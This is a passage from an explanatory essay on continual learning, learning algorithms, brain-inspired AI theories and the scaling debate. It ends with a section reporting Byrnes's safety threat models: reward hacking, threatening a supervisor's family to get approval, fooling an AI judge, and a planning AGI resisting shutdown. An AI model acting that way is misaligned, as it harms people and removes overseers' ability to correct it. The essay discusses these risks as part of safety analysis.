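| 1 trillion | about 540 trillion | 540 |

The last three rows are extrapolations. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found some support for the middle two in earlier work by Springer and colleagues. In that work, billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent problem at 2 trillion. The last row is only a rough guide, because it is for a model over 3,000 times larger than any Hernandez-Garcia's team tested. If it is roughly right, a very large model could finish pretraining with little trouble, and the problem would matter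 mainly for one that kept learning for years.

The decline was also small, and for many of the models the measure of learning speed changed by a few per cent or less. But it did not depend on abrupt switches between languages, since three of the smaller models showed it when all eight languages were mixed together from the start. All the models used weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, at its usual strength. The study shows that scale alone probably won't prevent plasticity loss, but a simple fix might, because it did not test stronger weight decay or continual backpropagation.

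### A step size for every weight

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own step size, which sets how far gradient descent moves that weight, and having the network learn the step sizes too. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that needed to change and preserve the rest of what the network had learned.

The idea goes back to IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992 and that *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes in full. IDBD keeps a fading record of recent changes to each weight. The weight's step size grows if the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as the record, and shrinks if it pushes the opposite way.

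Suppose a weight starts with a step size of 0.1 and an empty record, and the first example gives a push (the error times the input) of +2. The weight rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the record becomes 0.2. If the next push is also +2, IDBD multiplies it by the record to get 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, multiplies that by a small constant, say 0.1, and raises the step size by the resulting 4%, from 0.1 to about 0.104. A push of −2 would lower it to about 0.096. Over thousands of examples, the step size grows for an input that helps predict the answer, because it keeps pushing its weight in a consistent direction, and shrinks for random noise, which pushes back and forth.

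Adam also gives each weight its own step size, but it sets them based on the size of recent gradients. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, object that this ignores whether the new step sizes improve learning. IDBD instead adjusts the step sizes to reduce the error, using a second layer of gradient descent.

The other half of the proposal does depart from gradients. Sutton thinks following them builds new concepts too slowly, because it only moves in directions that already help. He would have the network continually generate new units without using gradients, test them, and keep the useful ones. His example of a simple version is continual backpropagation, in which the random resets generate units and backpropagation tests them.

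There is still little evidence for the combined method. Oak Lab's first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, which extends IDBD to neural networks. In the lab's own tests, it found the real pattern in noisy data where standard gradient descent failed, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Javed says developers would have to train a new language model from scratch, rather than switch an existing one to these algorithms, so that it learned its step sizes along with its knowledge. He expects results to get worse before they get better. The need to train new models makes the idea expensive to test at large scale.

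Machines can also discover learning rules through search. In Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, a population of agents plays games while a second network sets targets for their predictions and choices. Gradient descent moves the agents towards those targets, then adjusts the second network so that its targets lead to higher rewards. The rule DiscoRL found on 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. The new rule set better targets, but the agents still used backpropagation and gradient descent to reach them.

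### Fixes within deep learning

Most developers are trying to get the benefits of continual learning without starting again. The simplest approach is to put more in the prompt, but a standard transformer compares every token with every other, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would multiply it by 250,000. Patel considers this uneconomic without a new architecture, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). With external memory, the model avoids some of this computation by saving notes and looking up only the relevant ones. This works well for facts and past mistakes, but the model has to find the right note each time, and a skill may be hard to write down.

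Periodic retraining does change the weights. Javed gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the model for all of them. Training on a large and varied batch damages old knowledge much less than training on one example at a time. He accepts that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, but it does not let one user teach their own copy something specific.

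Researchers are also trying to reduce forgetting directly. *STABLE* (November 2026) is an optimiser that limits how far a model drifts as it learns. After 100 image tasks in a row, a model trained with it kept most of what it had learned, with an average accuracy of 73% and about 10 percentage points of forgetting.

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it processes text. Google's Titans architecture uses a separate memory network for this. As text comes in, the network predicts what is associated with each item, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Surprising text produces larger gradients and therefore larger changes, while a decay term gradually clears out old material. Google's later Nested Learning approach treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, with some updating every few words and others only rarely. The slow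 parts are meant to protect old knowledge while the fast ones pick up new information.

The original tests of both methods used models with about a billion weights or fewer, so they provide little evidence of how the methods perform at the size of the leading models. They do show that gradient descent can run during use. Someone can therefore agree with Sutton that learning should continue during use and still reject his view of how it should work.

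### Is continual learning the bottleneck?

Patel has made the best-known case that it is. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. His *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes.

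Labs pay for training environments that teach models to use particular software, such as Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel later argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. The first claim is too strong, since a worker who can learn on the job is still more useful with some training beforehand. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected a first version of continual learning within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

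Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. The interview's page quotes him as saying that the problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". He saw several weaknesses in current models besides their inability to remember what people tell them, so his forecast does not rest on continual learning alone.

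One reply is that software doesn't need to learn a job the way a person does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem is solved for good. This is convincing for a task that stays the same, such as formatting transcripts, but less so for the work of the video editor whom Patel described in 2026 to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The editor spends six months learning an employer's tastes, many of which are hard to put into instructions.

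According to Stellar Moments, Amodei replied that this might not be a real obstacle, because models may generalise well enough from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Not all the large labs share his confidence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named continual learning among the abilities that AI still lacks, and DeepMind's parent company is funding work on it.

As of late 2026, the leading models' weights still don't change while people use them. They carry information forward in long prompts and saved notes, and their developers release new versions every few months. Keeping past attempts in the prompt worked well in the agent experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, but that experiment covered far fewer tasks than an editor would do in six months.

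## Better objectives, new architectures or more scale

Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, thinks the brain's advantage may lie mostly in what it is trained to do. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers have neglected loss functions, preferring mathematically simple ones such as predicting the next token. He still suspects, as he did in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many loss functions that are more complicated. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he writes that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". If he is right, researchers can change the training objectives and keep backpropagation.

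### From a flinch to the word "spider"

People feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a famous scientist on a podcast, even though evolution could not have built podcasts or famous scientists into the brain's loss function. Marblestone takes his explanation from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and generates the rewards and training signals.

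The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. One of its visual areas can detect a small, dark thing moving quickly towards the body, and this triggers a flinch. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, tries to predict the flinch from the concepts active at the time. Each flinch, or its absence, corrects the prediction.

In a toy version, the predictor adds up the weights of the active concepts, and after each event it changes those weights by half the error:

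| Event | Predicted flinch | Actual flinch | New "spider" weight | New "kitchen" weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spider runs across the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The kitchen is empty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A spider runs across the bedroom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Now a friend says, "There's a spider on your back." The innate detector detects nothing, but the word "spider" activates the concept, and the predictor outputs 0.75. The steering subsystem can respond to that prediction, so the person shudders. Evolution only had to specify the flinch and its trigger. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including ones that predict whether the person is about to laugh or taste salt.

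The predictor learns easily because the flinch immediately provides the correct answer, and no error has to be propagated back through many layers. Forming the concept of a spider is harder, and in the theory the cortex does that.

Marblestone's main physical evidence comes from a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A learning machine can be built by repeating a few kinds of parts, much as an eight-layer transformer needs hardly more code than a three-layer one. An innate circuit has to connect particular neurons without learning, so those neurons probably need distinctive proteins to recognise each other.

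The cell types suggest that evolution put a lot of detailed wiring into these regions, but they don't suggest that the wiring trains the cortex. The same regions control breathing and body temperature, which would need special circuits even in an animal that never learned anything. Fruit flies are better evidence, because they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. Even a very small brain therefore seems to use many training signals. Marblestone himself calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

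It is also unclear how much of this AI needs. Marblestone concedes that language models learned language without the social instincts that help children learn it. He also reports Byrnes's view that a system needs far less of a steering subsystem to be intelligent than to have humanlike ethics. The elaborate rewards that evolution produced may therefore matter more for an AI's goals than for what it can learn.

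### Predicting anything from anything else

Marblestone also suspects that an area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, which he calls omnidirectional inference. It might predict the sight of a dog from its bark, the bark from the sight, or a person's own flinch from either. A language model, by contrast, is trained to estimate the next token from the previous ones. With only ten variables, there are 1,022 ways to treat some as known and infer the rest, so training a separate network for each would quickly become impractical.

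Patel asked why developers couldn't just train a model to predict everything from everything, and Marblestone said that this "may be the way". Google did something similar in 2018, when it used ordinary backpropagation to train BERT to fill in randomly chosen missing words. But some researchers think the brain uses a different kind of model, which scores how well a combination of values fits together and searches for one that scores well. Such a model might need a different learning algorithm. Marblestone left the question open, and said the brain could be using "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers.

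Byrnes accepts the same division of the brain but thinks AI lacks the other half. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he calls the cortex's learning algorithm the "secret sauce" of human intelligence and argues that nobody has found it. Nobody has turned any of the dozens of theories about the cortex's six layers into a program that can do what a cortex does. He expects AGI to use a new form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world, plans with it and keeps updating it. That would require a new learning algorithm, weights that change during use and a carefully designed reward.

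One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had built models of the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly what transformers do. If so, AGI would be a language model plus some equivalent of the missing subcortical parts, which is closer to Marblestone's view.

### LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October 2026 he said that large language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what is missing or comes next, instead of every detail. Given a video of a windy street, it could learn to predict that a car will turn without predicting how each leaf will move. LeCun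 wants to change the objective and the architecture, but JEPA still learns by gradient descent.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wants AI systems to learn through updates that don't follow a gradient. He co-founded Ndea in 2025 to develop program synthesis, which searches for a short program that explains a few examples. If three pictures are each flipped from left to right, the program "flip it" fits them all and will work on a fourth, while a network trained from scratch might need thousands of examples. Ndea still uses deep learning to guide the search. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 has made Chollet's case harder to make. He could reply that the model was searching as it reasoned, but it learned to do that through gradient descent.

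Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an "age of research", but with bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He said he had ideas about the cause but could not discuss them freely, so it isn't clear which kind of change he wants. One hint is his interest in value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a queen knows at once that something has gone wrong, whereas a method like GRPO scores only the final result. Adding a value function would improve the training signal without giving up backpropagation.

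### The case for scale

The scaling hypothesis is that simple, general methods will keep improving with more computing power and data until they reach AGI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured this improvement. When they chose the model size well, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training. Ten times as much computation multiplied the loss by 0.89, and a million times as much would halve it. Halving a loss from 4 to 2 is a large improvement, because it reduces perplexity from about 55 to about 7.

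Several company leaders still expect this to continue. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that spending more money on AI appeared to bring "continuous and predictable gains". A year later, Dario Amodei told Patel that he still believed "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote in 2017. He thinks clever techniques matter much less than a short list of basics, including computing power, good data and an objective that scales. Because his list includes an objective, his disagreement with Marblestone is partly about how simple that objective can be.

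Language models have also kept overcoming supposed barriers. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. In 2025 a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who worked with mathematics wrote that OpenAI's o3 would produce a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were proving major conjectures.

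Another commenter pointed out that several newer architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, match transformers without substantially beating them. This suggests most of the improvement comes from scale. But someone replied that these architectures might all have hit a limit of the overall approach. They are all trained with backpropagation, so comparing them cannot show what a different learning algorithm would do.

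### Could a network learn a better way to learn?

Scaling could also produce a better learning algorithm without anyone designing it. Evolution is a very crude search, yet it produced brains that learn far faster than it does. Gradient descent might likewise find a network whose fixed weights carry out a better learning procedure. Small models provide some evidence for this. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) showed that one simplified transformer layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its prompt, and that small trained transformers learned to do something very similar.

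Byrnes doubts this could go far enough. In the discussion of his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook as a prompt. He predicts that it could not build on the book's ideas, because it must understand matrices and matrix multiplication before it can understand eigenvectors, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to work through those steps. A person who studies the book for weeks changes the connections in her brain, so the next time she opens it, she can build on what she already understands about matrices.

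A commenter replied that the model can write down what it has worked out. Text from the last layer goes back into the first, so a chain of reasoning can have far more steps than the network has layers. Byrnes answered that the model must still interpret its notes with the same weights, and that the notes would make no more sense to it than the textbook did. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its early layers could use quickly, but admitted that this could be very inefficient.

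Nobody had run the experiment when they were arguing about it. Byrnes's point about depth is sound for a single pass through the network, but whether he is right that notes cannot help depends on how much a model can absorb from a good explanation. Researchers could measure that by leaving a smaller subject out of the training data.

In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argued that people would design AGI's learning algorithm themselves. He wrote that learning algorithms are simple enough for people to write and too slow to test millions of times, and that people had invented all the well-known ones. DiscoRL's machine-discovered rule is now a partial exception, though its designers still chose the framework for the search.

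### What the 2026 results test

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

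Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research judgement in *TasteVal*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

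Developers publish little about how they train their newest models. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the publicly known method is still pretraining followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An unpublished technique may have helped, but no leading developer has announced abandoning backpropagation. The results are therefore strong evidence that current methods can produce very high-quality original work.

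They are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that reinforcement learning could take models beyond human knowledge wherever something like Lean can reward a correct answer. Mathematics is the best case for this, and AI experiments also give fairly quick feedback. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) reports LeCun's view that current AI mostly replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software.

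Neither result tests whether a model can learn a physical skill from a few attempts or keep learning a job for months. Byrnes's standard is that an AI should be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He also wrote in March 2026 that language models had not come up with useful new concepts in mathematics. The October proof may or may not contain one, since the Lean check shows only that the proof is correct.

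Even if AGI needs a new learning algorithm, current models might find it. In 2025 Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be elegant but take people a very long time to find. People had also failed for 35 years to prove the local smoothing conjecture before AI proved it. Byrnes expected language models to be no more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI, but *TasteVal* makes that look less likely.

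The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new approach could come soon anyway. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting another *t* years. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years. An advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five years. These estimates are very rough because each is based on a single past breakthrough. Alexander also argues, more convincingly, that laboratories could scale up a new method much faster than they scaled up transformers because they already have enormous amounts of computing power.

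### Preparing for the right kind of AGI

The disagreement about learning algorithms also affects how researchers try to make AGI safe. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano, who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, argued that researchers should prepare for AGI built from known methods. He called such AGI "prosaic" because it would need no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Researchers can study known methods now, and if those methods are enough, AGI could arrive with little time left to prepare. Christiano also expected some of the work to remain useful if AGI turned out differently.

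Byrnes is preparing for a brain-like learner that chooses its actions through reinforcement learning and planning. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he explains that programmers would have to write its reward function as code, and that a capable system would find unintended ways to score well. One program learned to win at tic-tac-toe on an infinite board by playing so far away that its opponent crashed. An AGI rewarded whenever its supervisor pressed an "approve" button might threaten the supervisor's family.

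Using another AI as the judge would not solve the problem, because the system could learn to fool it. Byrnes also doubts that developers could keep correcting mistakes, since a system that plans well would foresee being switched off and try to prevent it. The human brain gives him some hope, because he thinks it also learns through reinforcement and planning, yet most people care about others. He concludes that some reward function must make this possible, and he wants researchers to find it.

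If Byrnes is right, the consequences could be very serious if safety researchers prepare only for language models. He guesses that a brain-like AGI could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card, and that going from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. If so, rules that rely on monitoring large data centres would miss most of the people able to build it. Both figures are based on his view of the brain, but the warning would still matter if the true numbers were many times larger.

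If Byrnes is wrong, researchers could spend years designing rewards for a kind of AI that nobody builds. Marblestone says the brain mapping he wants would cost hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars and might take about ten years, which would be too late if AGI arrives within a few years. But Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to lead to superintelligence, so a small group could work on his scenario without taking many people away from work on language models.

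Some of that group's work could also apply to language models. Byrnes mostly excludes language models from his warning because he thinks their abilities still come mainly from imitating people. As developers train agents with more reinforcement learning, that exclusion becomes less reliable, and the choice of reward matters more for models trained with backpropagation too.
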